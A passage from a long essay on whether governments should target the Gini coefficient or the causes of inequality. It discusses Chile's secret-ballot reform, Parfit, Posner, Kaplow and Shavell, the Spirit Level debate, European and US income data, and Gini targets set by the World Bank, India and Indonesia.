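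If controlling votes was worth something to landlords, buyers should have paid extra for land that came with obedient workers. In their later study, Baland and Robinson collected 1,117 newspaper advertisements for farms of more than 50 hectares, from August 1956 to December 1960. The average inflation-adjusted price per hectare fell by 36% after the reform, and it fell furthest in provinces with many inquilinos. They attribute a drop of about 25% to the loss of political control. This figure is uncertain because the advertisements gave asking prices, not sale prices, and inflation was high. Fear that a left-wing government would seize estates might also have lowered prices. Baland and Robinson reply that land reform did not become a serious prospect until the mid-1960s, and that share prices rose after a Conservative won the 1958 presidential election.

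The Chilean reform is a good example of what Naidu wants, and much of its effect might not have shown up in a measure of income inequality. In the model, when the rent is large enough to secure obedience, the landlord pays nothing extra for the vote, so ending his control of it need not change the worker's wage. The reform also removed only one use of the threat, since, as Baland and Robinson point out, an employer can still punish anything he can see, such as joining a union or a demonstration. Neither study tested a wage subsidy, so Naidu's worry about tax credits remains an inference from how landlords behaved.

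### Three routes to the same coefficient

An index can also fall when nobody has gained anything. Take again the five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, whose Gini coefficient is 0.40. A government could lower the coefficient to about 0.23 in any of three ways. It could destroy 60 of the top income. It could tax the richest person about 34 and divide the money equally among the other four. Or, if the richest person owns the only water company and overcharges each of the others by about 8.6, it could end the overcharge.

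| Policy | Resulting incomes | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 200 | 0.40 |
| Destroy 60 of the top income | 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 | 140 | 0.23 |
| Tax the top income and share the money | 18.6, 28.6, 38.6, 48.6, 65.7 | 200 | 0.23 |
| End the overcharge | 18.6, 28.6, 38.6, 48.6, 65.7 | 200 | 0.23 |

As with the underpaying employer, the tax works only while it continues, whereas the cheaper water lasts until someone restores the overcharge.

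The last row also depends on counting cheaper water as income. Ordinary income statistics record the money people receive, not the prices they pay. They would still put the four customers on 10, 20, 30 and 40, with the owner on 65.7, for a coefficient of 0.32. A finance ministry that wanted the lowest official figure would therefore choose the tax over the reform, and would have no reason to prefer the tax to destroying the 60.

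Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) challenges the belief that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Someone who holds this belief must say that a natural disaster is in one way a change for the better if the better-off lose all their extra resources and nobody gains. On the widest version of the belief, it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

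Most egalitarians care about things besides equality, so they can say that the disaster made things worse overall. Parfit (2012) objects that nothing about it was good. He insists on this because a moral theory can reach the right verdict and still be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome. Some philosophers are not persuaded, and *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection.

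The levelling-down objection doesn't apply to people who dislike inequality for its effects. If the richest person in the example used the extra 60 to control the other four, destroying it might help them. Parfit also exempts people who object to the unjust way an inequality arose, since they need not think the inequality is bad in itself. He describes an alternative, the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On that view, we can see that destroying the 60 is a loss without comparing people's incomes.

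The objection is therefore stronger against valuing a low Gini coefficient for its own sake than against using it as a target, because a government could aim for 0.23 and still reject any policy that helps nobody. Designers of automated decision systems face the same choice when they can close a gap between groups by making results worse for one of them.

### Inequality as a relation between people

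Even with that rule in place, you can't tell the tax from the end of the overcharge by looking at the coefficient. Many philosophers think the difference matters a great deal. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, complains that egalitarian writers had become preoccupied with compensating people for bad luck. In her view, the aim is to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to one another as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) treats this relational view and the demand for equal shares of some good as the two main strands of egalitarianism.

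T. M. Scanlon (2019), in *Precis of why does inequality matter?*, compares two societies in which 99% of people have the same tolerable income. The remaining 1% are much richer in one society and much poorer in the other. Scanlon notes that the two may have the same Gini coefficient, although the objections to their inequality differ. Where a few are very poor, we worry about what it is like to live so far below everyone else. Where a few are very rich, the objection depends on who they are. A handful of rich entertainers with no special power may not matter much, but it is a serious problem if the rich own all the businesses in which others must work.

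The two societies can have the same Gini coefficient only within narrow limits. If the poor 1% in one society have nothing, its coefficient is just 0.01, and the other society has the same figure only if its rich 1% have about twice the usual income. If those rich people have a hundred times the usual income, their society's coefficient is 0.49. The Gini coefficient is therefore barely affected by the destitution of a small minority, which is a more serious fault than the one Scanlon mentions.

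Scanlon lists several separate objections to inequality. It can mark some people as inferior, give the rich control over others' lives, deprive poor children of a fair chance to develop their abilities, or make politics unfair. A public agency can also wrong people by giving them less than it gives others for no good reason. Each objection calls for a different remedy. For instance, cash may not remove a stigma based on race, and better schools won't stop a rich donor from buying influence. He thinks redistributive taxes can be justified, but wants egalitarians to concentrate on the institutions that produce unequal incomes.

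The case for treating causes separately is weaker if the separate problems make one another worse. *Scanlon on Social and Material Inequality* (2013) argues that the objections to inequality interact and are more powerful together. A worker who is poor, looked down on and without political influence may be easier to bully than one who is only poor. Someone who weighed each objection alone would then underestimate the total harm.

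Anderson raises a harder problem in *What Should Egalitarians Want?*, her Cato Unbound reply to the libertarian Will Wilkinson, who also calls inequality a symptom. She agrees that governments should attack the root causes of injustice, but she thinks economic inequality is one of them. As the gap between the rich and everyone else grows, the rich buy their own schooling, security and transport, and so lose interest in paying for public versions. They also have more money to spend on lobbying. She cites a study by the political scientist Larry Bartels in which the views of high-income constituents had a great deal of influence on American senators' votes and those of low-income constituents had none.

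Graham answers that when inequality causes some other harm, a particular injustice usually lets it do so, and a government should fix that injustice. If the police treat poor people badly, it should change the police rather than make the poor richer. The secret ballot worked this way, since it left landlords their land but stopped them from using their wealth to control votes. This answer is less convincing when the rich can use their influence to block the rule that would restrain them. If Anderson is right about lobbying, a government may have to lower inequality before it can fix the injustices that make it harmful.

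### Identifying, reaching and agreeing on causes

A government has to know the causes of inequality to treat them one by one. In Chile, researchers could date the change to a single day and compare places where it should have mattered a lot with places where it should not. Few causes of inequality can be studied this way. Graham looks for causes by asking what today's rich would have done in 1960, and he answers that most startup founders would have joined big companies or become professors. The question is sensible, but the answers are guesses, and he asks it mainly about the kind of rich people he knows best.

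Causes may also do harm only in combination. A Chilean landlord could control his workers' votes because they had something to lose and because he could see how they voted. Removing either condition would have ended his control, so it makes no sense to ask which did more harm. Needing to remove only one cause can make the harm easier to end. Chile didn't have to reform its whole rural labour market, because printing a new ballot paper was enough.

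A government must then be able to act on the cause it has found. The people who benefit from a cause will usually defend it, and landlords who controlled votes were well placed to do so. Baland and Robinson think the ballot reform passed mainly because the president, Carlos Ibáñez, was gambling on disrupting the established parties. Naidu admits that many policy experts consider it naive to try to rebuild the labour movement. He adds that firms now spread production over long chains of suppliers, so low-paid workers seldom work for the companies that make the large profits, and a union that bargains with their employer can't reach those profits. A government can still tax and transfer while it waits for a chance to change the causes.

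Disagreement about the causes of inequality may be the biggest obstacle to treating them one by one. Naidu and Cochrane are both confident about the causes, and at least one of them is badly wrong about unions. The two-cause model gives an idea of how sure a government needs to be before it targets one cause. Suppose only one cause is harmful, the government doesn't know which, and both are equally costly to cut, with the cost rising as the square of the cut. If the government spends its whole budget on one cause, it achieves 100% of the possible reduction in harm if it chose correctly and nothing if it didn't. If it lowers the index instead, it cuts both causes equally and achieves 71% either way. On average, backing one cause is better only if the government is more than 71% sure of its choice. If it is 80% sure, it would do slightly better still by spending about 94% of the budget on the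 likelier cause, which cuts that cause four times as much as the other and achieves 82% on average.

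## The case for reducing inequality in general

A government that is unsure which cause of inequality does the harm has a reason to lower inequality as a whole. It has a second reason if inequality sustains its own causes. The legal scholar Eric Posner considers this possibility in *How inequality undermines institutions*, a 2021 commentary on work by the political philosophers Debra Satz and Stuart White.

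Satz and White give three reasons for reducing inequality of income and wealth. Inequality harms well-being, partly by slowing growth and making society less stable. It often results from unfairness, such as past injustices. It also creates new unfairness by giving the rich too much political influence and dividing people into something like castes.

Posner first responds that different reasons for reducing inequality imply different remedies. Victims of a historical injustice usually want public recognition as well as money, and a higher income tax won't provide that recognition. The tax might even take money from victims who are richer than average, as some victims of communist expropriations are. If a few firms dominate a market, redistribution leaves them dominant and the waste continues. Antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and cartels, could reduce both the waste and the inequality.

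Posner says that some Western policy analysts have traditionally specialised in markets or politics and proposed repairs there, while others have used taxes and transfers to make incomes fairer. They assumed that inequality would decline as institutions improved. But inequality has risen for several decades, and in some countries, most clearly the United States, many institutions have got worse at the same time. Posner therefore wonders whether the analysts had the causation at least partly backwards, and whether institutions work well only where people are already fairly equal.

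### How inequality could damage institutions

In a textbook market with perfect competition, who starts out rich doesn't affect efficiency, because a talented founder with no money can borrow it. Real lenders can't easily tell who is talented, so a poor founder may have to spend years working for someone else to prove herself, and her employer may make her sign a contract that forbids her to compete with the firm. An equally talented rich founder can pay for his own company and start at once.

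Inequality also distorts cost-benefit analysis, in which officials approve a project if people would pay more for it than it costs. Suppose a bridge would cost $1 million. A thousand rich commuters would each pay $1,500 for it, and 10,000 poor residents would each pay $40 to avoid the noise. The benefits exceed the harm by $1.1 million, which is more than the bridge costs, so officials would approve it. If the residents were as rich as the commuters, they might pay $100 each to avoid the same noise, and officials would reject the bridge. Officials could adjust the figures for wealth, but Posner notes that they have no agreed way to do it.

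Government officials usually earn less than the people they regulate, so they may be tempted to move to the industry, where their knowledge of the government's investigative methods is valuable. Posner adds that highly paid industries such as finance will attract more talented regulators than agriculture will, so the quality of regulation will vary for reasons unrelated to need.

Rich people and companies can hire the best lawyers, overwhelm an opponent with paperwork, and extract a settlement just by threatening to sue. People who don't expect a fair hearing will be less willing to sign contracts or improve their property. Posner points out that this hurts the rich too, because a company that can always win in court can't make a promise that others will rely on.

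Money also buys political influence, and the rich can use that influence to block limits on political spending. In the United States, the Supreme Court has struck down many such limits. Its 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, for example, struck down restrictions on political spending by companies.

Posner considers the reply that people take risks only if they can get rich by succeeding. He accepts that a working market will produce some inequality, but thinks real markets almost certainly pay some people more than is needed to get them to take the risk. All his mechanisms are plausible, but he measures none of them and says the subject badly needs rigorous empirical work.

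### Why repairs might not last

If Posner is right, the causes of inequality are linked, as in the two-cause model when r is positive. Another small model, again with invented numbers, shows what this would mean for a government that repairs institutions one at a time. Suppose the damage to institutions each year equals the previous year's inequality after transfers, and inequality before transfers is 20 plus half the damage. Without transfers, damage and inequality both settle at 40.

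If the government repairs half the damage once, inequality falls to 30. But an inequality of 30 causes damage of 30 the next year, which raises inequality to 35, and within a few years both are almost back at 40. If the government instead makes transfers that lower inequality by 10 every year, the damage falls too, and inequality after transfers eventually settles at 20. Half of that fall comes from the transfers and half from institutions recovering, even though the government did not need to know which institutions were failing.

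| Policy | Damage in the long run | Inequality before transfers | Inequality after transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Repair half the damage once | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Transfers of 10 every year | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Lasting reform that halves the damage from any given inequality | 13.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Transfers of 10 every year, if inequality does not affect the damage | 40 | 40 | 30 |

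A lasting reform protects institutions better than transfers do. An effective limit on political spending, for example, would stop the rich from turning their money into influence. Posner's case for general redistribution therefore depends on his premise that such reforms usually fail. He argues that rich people can pay lawyers and consultants to get round rules on elections, school admissions or competition, and can press for loopholes while legislators are writing the rules. He accepts that redistribution may not be needed to protect institutions in countries that can limit political spending effectively.

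Posner also concludes that if relative wealth is what damages institutions, burning a billionaire's dollar does a little good even though nobody receives it. Parfit's levelling-down objection doesn't apply, because Posner values equality for its effects rather than for its own sake. In the model, destroying 10 would protect institutions just as much as transferring 10. But the transfer also gives the money to someone, so a government that could do either would have no reason to burn it.

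It is unclear why rich people who can block a campaign-finance law would allow large-scale redistribution. Posner gives two answers. One is that a majority will more readily support payments it can see than technical changes to antitrust law, which is reasonable. The other is that the rich also benefit from institutions that work, but this would give them an equally good reason to accept the smaller reforms, which he says they resist.

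Posner concedes that people can also avoid taxes or move their capital abroad, though he considers the extent of the problem uncertain. He thinks taxes may interfere less with liberty than limits on how much parents can spend on their children's education. But he warns that equal incomes could hide large differences in early childhood development. A government that saw its inequality figures improve might then give less attention to the children who needed help.

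### Leaving redistribution to the income tax

Economists have a separate argument for using taxes that doesn't depend on inequality feeding back into institutions. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, ask whether courts should favour the poor, for example by making rich people pay more than the harm they cause in accidents and poor people less.

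People often object to redistributive taxes because they discourage work, but a rich person has no more reason to work if the courts take an extra 1% of their income than if the tax office does. Basing damages on income also leads rich people to spend too much on avoiding accidents and poor people too little. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that a government could redistribute the same money through the income tax without distorting how much people spend on avoiding accidents.

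In their example, when everyone pays for exactly the harm they cause, accidents cost each person $1,000 on average, including the cost of taking care. If damages depend on income, this cost ranges from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone with $100,000. The income tax takes 20% of income above $10,000, and people below that level receive 20% of the shortfall. The government could abolish the income-based damages and change the tax so that each person's combined tax and accident costs stayed the same.

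| Income | Tax plus accident cost, income-based damages | Tax plus accident cost, equal damages and new tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2,000 + $500 = −$1,500 | −$2,500 + $1,000 = −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $8,000 + $1,250 = $9,250 | $8,250 + $1,000 = $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 + $2,000 = $20,000 | $19,000 + $1,000 = $20,000 |

Nobody is worse off or has a reason to work more or less than before. But if incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, the government collects $250 more per person. That money had been wasted because people got too much or too little care, and the government can use it to make everyone better off.

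The argument applies only to a rule that a court or legislature has made less efficient to help the poor. A competition law that ends a monopolist's overcharge usually makes the economy more efficient, so a government can adopt it whatever its effect on the Gini coefficient. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that people notice what the legal rule costs them, and that it affects people with the same income in the same way. In their formal model, people care only about their money, their work and the costs of accidents, so the model does not cover Naidu's worry about employers' power.

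Sanchirico (1997), in *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity*, drops the assumption that everyone is equally good at avoiding accidents. Someone's accident record may then be evidence, beyond their income, that they are badly off. He argues that some departure from the efficient rule is always worthwhile, because the first small departure wastes almost nothing. Suppose raising damages x% above the harm wastes x² dollars and moves 10x dollars to people who are worse off. A 1% increase wastes $1 to move $10, but a 10% increase wastes $100 to move $100.

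Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, accept Sanchirico's reasoning but deny that following it would generally help the poor. They imagine a society of equally rich yacht owners, some of whom are clumsy. Clumsy owners cause more collisions and dent their Rolls-Royces, so by Sanchirico's reasoning the courts should charge them less than the harm they cause. The rule would favour the clumsy, who are no poorer than anyone else. Sanchirico does claim that the rule should help people with low incomes where income explains most of the difference in well-being, so the disagreement is partly about how often it does. *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* lists further exceptions, including tax evasion and people who don't notice the incentives that a legal rule creates.

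More recent critics doubt that the government will make the necessary tax change. Lee Fennell and Richard McAdams argue that passing any tax law takes political effort. Alex Raskolnikov surveyed changes to American trade, immigration and other laws since about 1990 and found that Congress seldom compensated the people those changes hurt. Liscow argues in *Democratic Law and Economics* that voters think the rich deserve some of their income and the poor don't deserve free cash, and that a democracy will therefore have to redistribute partly through its legal rules.

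Liscow argued earlier, in *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap*, that policymakers should use whichever method reduces income inequality most efficiently, which may sometimes be a legal rule.

Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, replies that Congress passed 62 major tax laws between 1980 and 2019, so changing taxes can't be very hard. He adds that taxes need to respond only to the combined effect of all legal changes, not to each one separately, though he admits that nobody can prove they do. He also grants that legal rules might have been the best option between 1895 and 1913, when the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution ruled out the federal income tax.

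Even if taxes respond too little, Weisbach thinks legal rules are a poor substitute, because a party that favours the rich can use them too. Suppose one government's rules move $100 to the poor, the next government's rules move $70 back, and each dollar moved wastes 20 cents. The country has then wasted $34 to move a net $30 to the poor.

Kaplow and Shavell compare two ways of reaching the same distribution of income, and they assume that courts apply either rule as written. That assumption fails if inequality corrupts the courts, as in Posner's feedback. Taxes are still the better way to redistribute under their argument, but the government then has a reason to redistribute more.

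### Japan, Sweden and *The Spirit Level*

The boldest claim for reducing inequality in general comes from the epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett. In *The Spirit Level* (2009), they compare rich countries and argue that people in more equal ones live longer and trust each other more. They point out that an American baby is twice as likely as a Japanese baby to die before its first birthday, although Japan has a much lower average income and spends much less on health care. The University of York, where both have worked, lists low social mobility, violence and mental illness among the other problems they attribute to inequality.

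They also claim that it doesn't matter how a country becomes more equal. In an interview quoted in the blog post *Income Inequality & "Social Dysfunction"* (2010), Pickett says that Sweden starts with quite large income differences and reduces them through taxes and benefits, whereas Japan's differences are smaller to begin with. She says "it's the level of equality they achieve that matters." If she is right, a government can target an index of after-tax inequality without worrying much about the causes.

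Comparing Japan and Sweden can't establish this, since they differ in many other ways that affect health. Critics also question the evidence that inequality does the damage. Saunders (2010), in *Beware False Prophets*, a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, re-examined the correlations in Wilkinson and Pickett's book and concluded that most of them do not stand up. *The inequality book that shaped a decade is coming apart* is more sympathetic. It calls some early criticism overwrought and notes that Wilkinson and Pickett also relied on many studies more sophisticated than their own graphs. It cites a 2011 review by Karen Rowlingson, who found general agreement that inequality and social problems are correlated. But it concludes that the book does not establish causality.

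### A meta-analysis of 168 studies

In 2014 the social psychologist Nicolas Sommet read *The Spirit Level* and was, in his words, "totally convinced". He then looked at the data and found the associations less reliable than the book had led him to expect. His 2022 paper with Andrew Elliot, *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, compares American counties and states and reports effects on happiness and health equivalent to zero.

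Most earlier reviews had found a link between inequality and mental health. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* describes a meta-analysis that combined the results of 12 studies and found a 19% higher risk of depression among people in more unequal populations. Another meta-analysis, of nine studies of any mental health difficulty, found an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations. A larger review in 2022, summarised in *Perspectives in poverty and mental health*, covered 42 studies and 7.7 million people and also associated inequality with poorer mental health.

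In November 2025, Sommet and four colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in *Nature*, covering 168 studies with more than 11 million participants. The team asked the researchers whose studies it already had for any unpublished results, according to *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), an article from the LIVES Centre, Sommet's own research centre. Journals seldom accept studies that find no effect, so a review of published work alone can make an effect look larger than it is.

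People in more unequal places did not, on average, report lower life satisfaction or happiness. The average effect was not statistically significant and was small enough to count as zero in practice. The published studies seemed to link inequality with poorer mental health, but they included too many small, noisy studies with large effects. After the team corrected for this, the average association fell to essentially zero. The team also tried 1,536 alternative statistical models and repeated its analysis on the Gallup World Poll, which surveyed about two million people in more than 150 countries.

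Inequality was associated with lower well-being where inflation was high, but with slightly higher well-being where inflation was low. It was also associated with poorer mental health in studies whose participants had lower incomes. Sommet's team calls inequality a catalyst that makes other problems worse. These exceptions to the average results come from a secondary search through more than 500 economic and social indicators, so they are less certain than the overall result.

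The result seriously weakens the claim that a narrower income gap makes people happier wherever it occurs. It doesn't address Wilkinson and Pickett's claims about infant deaths or violence. *Economic Inequality Does Not Cause Lower Subjective Ratings of Well-Being* (2026), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, points out that the result also doesn't show that poverty is harmless. Poor people generally report lower well-being than rich people in the same society, so Sommet suggests that governments that want to improve mental health should focus on lifting people out of poverty.

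The data are also observational, so some other feature of unequal places could be cancelling out harm that inequality does. The team judged about 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. The average for well-being did not depend on the quality of the studies, but they could all share a flaw. Rakesh, Shiba, Lamont and several colleagues (2025) still argue, in *Economic Inequality and Mental Health*, that inequality harms mental health beyond the effects of poverty itself, partly because people compare themselves with others.

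The meta-analysis does little to weaken Posner's argument, because it did not study courts, regulators or lending. A survey could miss even severe damage to them. If rich donors distort national policy, people in equal and unequal counties will suffer alike, so comparing counties will not reveal the harm. Comparing countries avoids that problem, but the effects on happiness might take decades to appear.

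### Market incomes in Europe and the United States

A country may have low inequality because incomes are fairly equal before taxes and transfers, or because taxes and transfers make them more equal. Many people assume that Europe is more equal than the United States because its governments redistribute more. Blanchet, Chancel and Gethin (2020) tested this assumption in *Why Is Europe More Equal than the United States?* by combining surveys, tax records and national accounts for 26 European countries from 1980 to 2017.

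Research has found that most of the difference in income inequality between the United States and Europe exists before redistribution. In 2017 the poorer half of American adults received 11.7% of pretax income, compared with 21% in Western Europe and 24% in Northern Europe. The richest 1% received 21% in the United States and about 11% in Western Europe. The gap is fairly new. In 1980 the poorer half of Americans received about 20% of pretax income, slightly more than the poorer half in Europe as a whole.

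European governments collect more tax, at 47% of national income against 28% in the United States. But they rely heavily on taxes on spending, which take a larger share of a poor person's income. In the United States, the richest tenth pay a tax rate more than 70% higher than the poorest half. After counting all taxes and transfers, Blanchet and colleagues conclude that the United States redistributes a larger share of national income to its poorest half than any European country does. This may be partly because a programme that tops up low incomes has to pay more when market incomes are lower.

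The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had reached the opposite conclusion. One reason is that Blanchet and colleagues count state pensions as pretax income. A retired person may have no other income, so counting the pension as a transfer makes a country with generous pensions seem to have very unequal market incomes and a government that redistributes a lot. Pensions make up 16% of national income in Europe and 5% in the United States. Blanchet and colleagues also include public services in income and divide public health spending equally among everyone, which adds a lot to the incomes of the poor.

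Their figures undermine Pickett's contrast between Sweden and Japan. The poorer half of Swedes receive more than 25% of pretax income, one of the highest shares in Europe. By this measure Sweden, like Japan in Pickett's account, has fairly small income differences before tax, so comparing the two countries can't show that redistribution works as well as equal market incomes.

European taxes may still do much to reduce inequality, because they can also affect pretax incomes. Blanchet and colleagues use the term "predistribution" for policies that affect these incomes, such as minimum wages and spending on education. Taxes pay for the schools, and high tax rates may discourage executives from bargaining for enormous salaries. Comparing incomes before and after tax doesn't measure either effect, and Blanchet and colleagues treat such indirect effects as a separate question.

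### Weakening the causes or offsetting them

In the feedback model, transfers lower inequality after transfers whether or not they help institutions recover. Inequality before transfers falls from 40 to 30 if the transfers weaken its causes, but stays at 40 if they only offset them. To find out which is happening, researchers should therefore track pretax incomes in the years after a large and lasting increase in redistribution.

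American history doesn't settle whether redistribution weakens the causes of inequality. Weisbach reports estimates by the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter for 1979 to 2014. Average income per person in the poorer half grew by 27% before taxes and transfers and by 59% after them. For the richest 1%, the figures were 157% and 105%. Redistribution offset much of the growth in inequality, but pretax inequality kept rising. It might have risen further without the transfers, and Weisbach thinks that Congress redistributed more because inequality was rising. If so, redistribution and pretax inequality would rise together even if redistribution weakened the causes.

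Researchers also disagree about how much redistribution offset the rise in the richest 1%'s share of income. Auten and Splinter's figures imply that this share grew by about 50% before tax and only 20% after tax. In the US data that Blanchet and colleagues use, it rose from 11% to 21% before tax and from 9% to 16% after tax between 1980 and 2017, so taxes and transfers offset much less of the rise.

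A better test would use an increase in redistribution that had nothing to do with recent changes in inequality, such as one that followed a court ruling. Even then, a fall in the pretax incomes of the rich would not be enough, because people who face higher taxes may work less or hide more of their income. Stronger evidence would be a rise in pretax wages at the bottom, together with changes in the mechanisms that Posner describes, with banks lending to more founders from poor families and legislators' votes following the views of rich constituents less closely. Sommet is starting to study another possible mechanism, in which income gaps make schools more competitive and so favour children from privileged families.

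Researchers could also compare places with different rules on political spending. If such spending is the main link, redistribution should lower pretax inequality more where the rich can spend freely on elections than where the law effectively limits their spending.

Repealing a long-standing programme would also help show how it had worked. In the model, if transfers had only offset the causes, inequality would return to 40 as soon as the transfers stopped. If they had weakened the causes, inequality would rise to 30 in the first year and 35 in the second, and approach 40 only gradually.

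## Making the Gini coefficient the objective in official plans and simulated economies

The World Bank and several governments have made the Gini coefficient a target, although researchers haven't settled whether redistribution weakens the causes of inequality or only offsets them. Computer scientists have gone further in simulations by letting an AI system set taxes and rewarding it for a better Gini score.

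### The World Bank's threshold

In 2024 the World Bank began to track the number of countries with high inequality. The Bank's *Inequality and Shared Prosperity* defines high inequality as a Gini coefficient above 0.40 (40 on the Bank's 0-to-100 scale). The Bank first planned to use 0.47, according to Devex's *World Bank's proposed inequality indicator too weak, experts warn*.

In *The World Bank's New Inequality Indicator*, Haddad, Mahler and colleagues (2024) explain why the Bank set its threshold for high inequality at 0.40. They looked for a level of inequality above which other outcomes get noticeably worse, but found too little evidence to pick one. The 0.40 threshold matched several earlier definitions and put about a third of countries in the high group. They also polled World Bank staff who work on poverty and inequality. The median answer was 0.40 for consumption inequality and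 0.45 for income inequality, but the Bank uses 0.40 for both.

By this count, 77 countries had high inequality in 2000 and 52 had it in 2022. Only 16 of the 52 were above 0.47, so the Bank's first plan would have counted fewer than a third as many. Lønborg and Yonzan (2026), in *Combining Income Growth with Inequality Reduction Benefits Everyone*, report 43 for 2024, down from 72 in 1995. The World Bank's *The geography of high inequality* gave an earlier count of 49 countries, with about 22% of the world's population.

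Haddad and colleagues think the downward trend is relatively clear, but many of the individual changes are doubtful. Between 2000 and 2022, countries crossed the threshold 79 times, and 22 countries crossed it more than once. Russia joined the high group in 2004, left in 2009, rejoined in 2012 and left again in 2014. When a country crossed, its coefficient changed by 0.049 on average. Such large jumps usually followed several years without a survey, and some happened because the country changed its survey methods. In 2022, the latest survey was more than five years old in 51 countries, and Trinidad and Tobago's dated from 1992.

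Counting countries also rewards some improvements much more than others. Twelve of the 52 countries were within 0.01 of the threshold, and researchers often ignore changes of that size because they are usually statistically insignificant. If all twelve improved by 0.01, the count would fall by almost a quarter. South Africa, at 0.63, could lower its coefficient by 0.20 without changing the count. A manager whose bonus depended on the count would therefore have more reason to work in Peru, at 0.403, than in South Africa.

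A country can also leave the high-inequality group without anyone becoming better off. Lønborg and Yonzan warn that a Gini coefficient can fall because the poor lose a smaller share of their income than the rich do, as happened in some countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Bank therefore also uses the Prosperity Gap, the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach $28 a day. The factor is 2 for someone on $14 and 4 for someone on $7.

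Suppose one person has $7 a day and another has $280. Their factors are 4 and 0.1, which average to a Prosperity Gap of 2.05. Their Gini coefficient is 0.48. If a disaster cuts the richer person's income to $28, the Gini coefficient improves to 0.30 but the Prosperity Gap worsens to 2.5, so someone watching both numbers would not mistake the disaster for progress.

### Income, consumption and missing rich people

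The World Bank measures inequality by income in most rich and Latin American countries and by consumption in most poorer ones, because those are the figures available. Inequality of consumption is usually lower than inequality of income, because rich people save part of their income and people who earn almost nothing in a bad year still consume food and other necessities.

The five people in the earlier example, with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, have a Gini coefficient of 0.40. If the richest saves 40, the second richest saves 5 and the poorest borrows 5, they consume 15, 20, 30, 35 and 60, and the coefficient for consumption is 0.26. A government could therefore lower its reported coefficient from 0.40 to 0.26 by surveying consumption instead of income, without changing what anyone earns or consumes.

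Haddad and colleagues found 18 countries with both income and consumption surveys in the same year. The Gini coefficient was on average 0.045 lower for consumption than for income. In the Philippines in 2021, it was 0.373 for consumption and 0.407 for income, so the country is above the 0.40 threshold for high inequality only when income is used. The researchers estimated that if every country used income, more than half would have coefficients above 0.40.

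Surveys also undercount top incomes because many of the richest people refuse to answer or understate what they earn. If a survey missed the person with 100 in the example, the coefficient for the other four would be 0.25. Researchers can use tax records to correct for this, but many poorer countries have few useful records, and different ways of combining them with surveys give different results. The World Bank doesn't make the correction. Haddad and colleagues expect the correction to put more countries above 0.40, but say the Bank would then have to reconsider that threshold.

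### India's claim to be among the most equal countries

In July 2025 India's Press Information Bureau, which publishes government announcements, said that a Gini coefficient of 0.255 made India the fourth most equal country in the world, after Slovakia, Slovenia and Belarus. The figure came from the World Bank and measured inequality in consumption in 2022–23. The Bank's figures for Slovakia and Slovenia measure inequality in income, so the ranking mixed two different measures.

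Other estimates for India appear in UNU-WIDER's *Are China and India highly unequal countries?*, from a United Nations research institute.

| What the estimate covers | Year | Gini coefficient for India |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, World Bank | 2022–23 | 0.255 |
| Consumption, UNU-WIDER | 2022–23 | 0.29 |
| Earnings from work | 2022 | 0.41 |
| Income after tax | 2022 | 0.50 |
| Income before tax, corrected for missing rich people | 2022 | 0.63 |

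The difference between the Gini coefficients for income and consumption is unusually large in India. It was 0.13 in 2012, in the latest survey that measured both, compared with a usual difference of 0.045 and less than 0.03 in China. Adding 0.13 to the World Bank's figure gives about 0.39, rather than the fairly low 0.30 that the usual difference would give. Direct estimates for income after tax are higher still.

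The highest figure, from the World Inequality Lab, isn't a fair comparison either, because it measures income before tax and its correction for missing rich people relies on assumptions that other economists dispute. Even without that figure, the evidence is strong that India is not among the most equal countries by income. It may be fairly equal in consumption, although a survey that misses rich households will understate consumption inequality too.

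The government could also point to an improvement from the World Bank's 2011–12 figure of 0.288. But India redesigned its consumption survey between the two rounds, so we can't tell how much of the fall reflects a real drop in inequality.

### Indonesia's and South Africa's targets

Indonesia has set Gini targets for many years. Its statistics agency measures household spending, although news reports often call the result income inequality.

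| Year | Official target | Measured coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.375–0.380 | 0.381 in March 2020 |
| 2025 | 0.379–0.382 | 0.375 in March 2025, 0.363 in September 2025 |
| 2027 | 0.362–0.367 | 0.368 in March 2026 |
| 2045 | 0.290–0.320 | |

The 2020 target comes from a speech by President Joko Widodo, reported in The Jakarta Post's *Govt hopes to tackle inequality between regions* (2019). *Indonesia's Population Inequality Widens* (Lidwina, 2020) gives the March 2020 result, which missed the target by 0.001, a difference too small to show that anything went wrong.

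The target for 2025, which Indonesia's president issued in a list of indicators (Presiden Republik Indonesia), was much easier. Pitaloka (2025) reports in *7 provinces in Indonesia with inequality levels above the national average* that the coefficient was 0.379 in March 2024 and 0.381 in September 2024. Both figures were already within the target range, so Indonesia could meet the target without lowering the coefficient. The coefficient fell to 0.375 in March 2025 and to 0.363 in September (Tempo, *BPS*, 2026).

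In May 2026 President Prabowo Subianto announced the target range for 2027 and said that the gap between rich and poor should keep narrowing, according to VOI's *Prabowo Targets Poverty Reduction, Widening the Rich-Poor Gap*. But the range again included the latest figure published by then. The coefficient for March 2026 rose to 0.368 (Erik and Sabini, 2026, *Tingkat Ketimpangan Pengeluaran di Indonesia Naik, Gini Ratio Maret 2026 Capai 0,368*).

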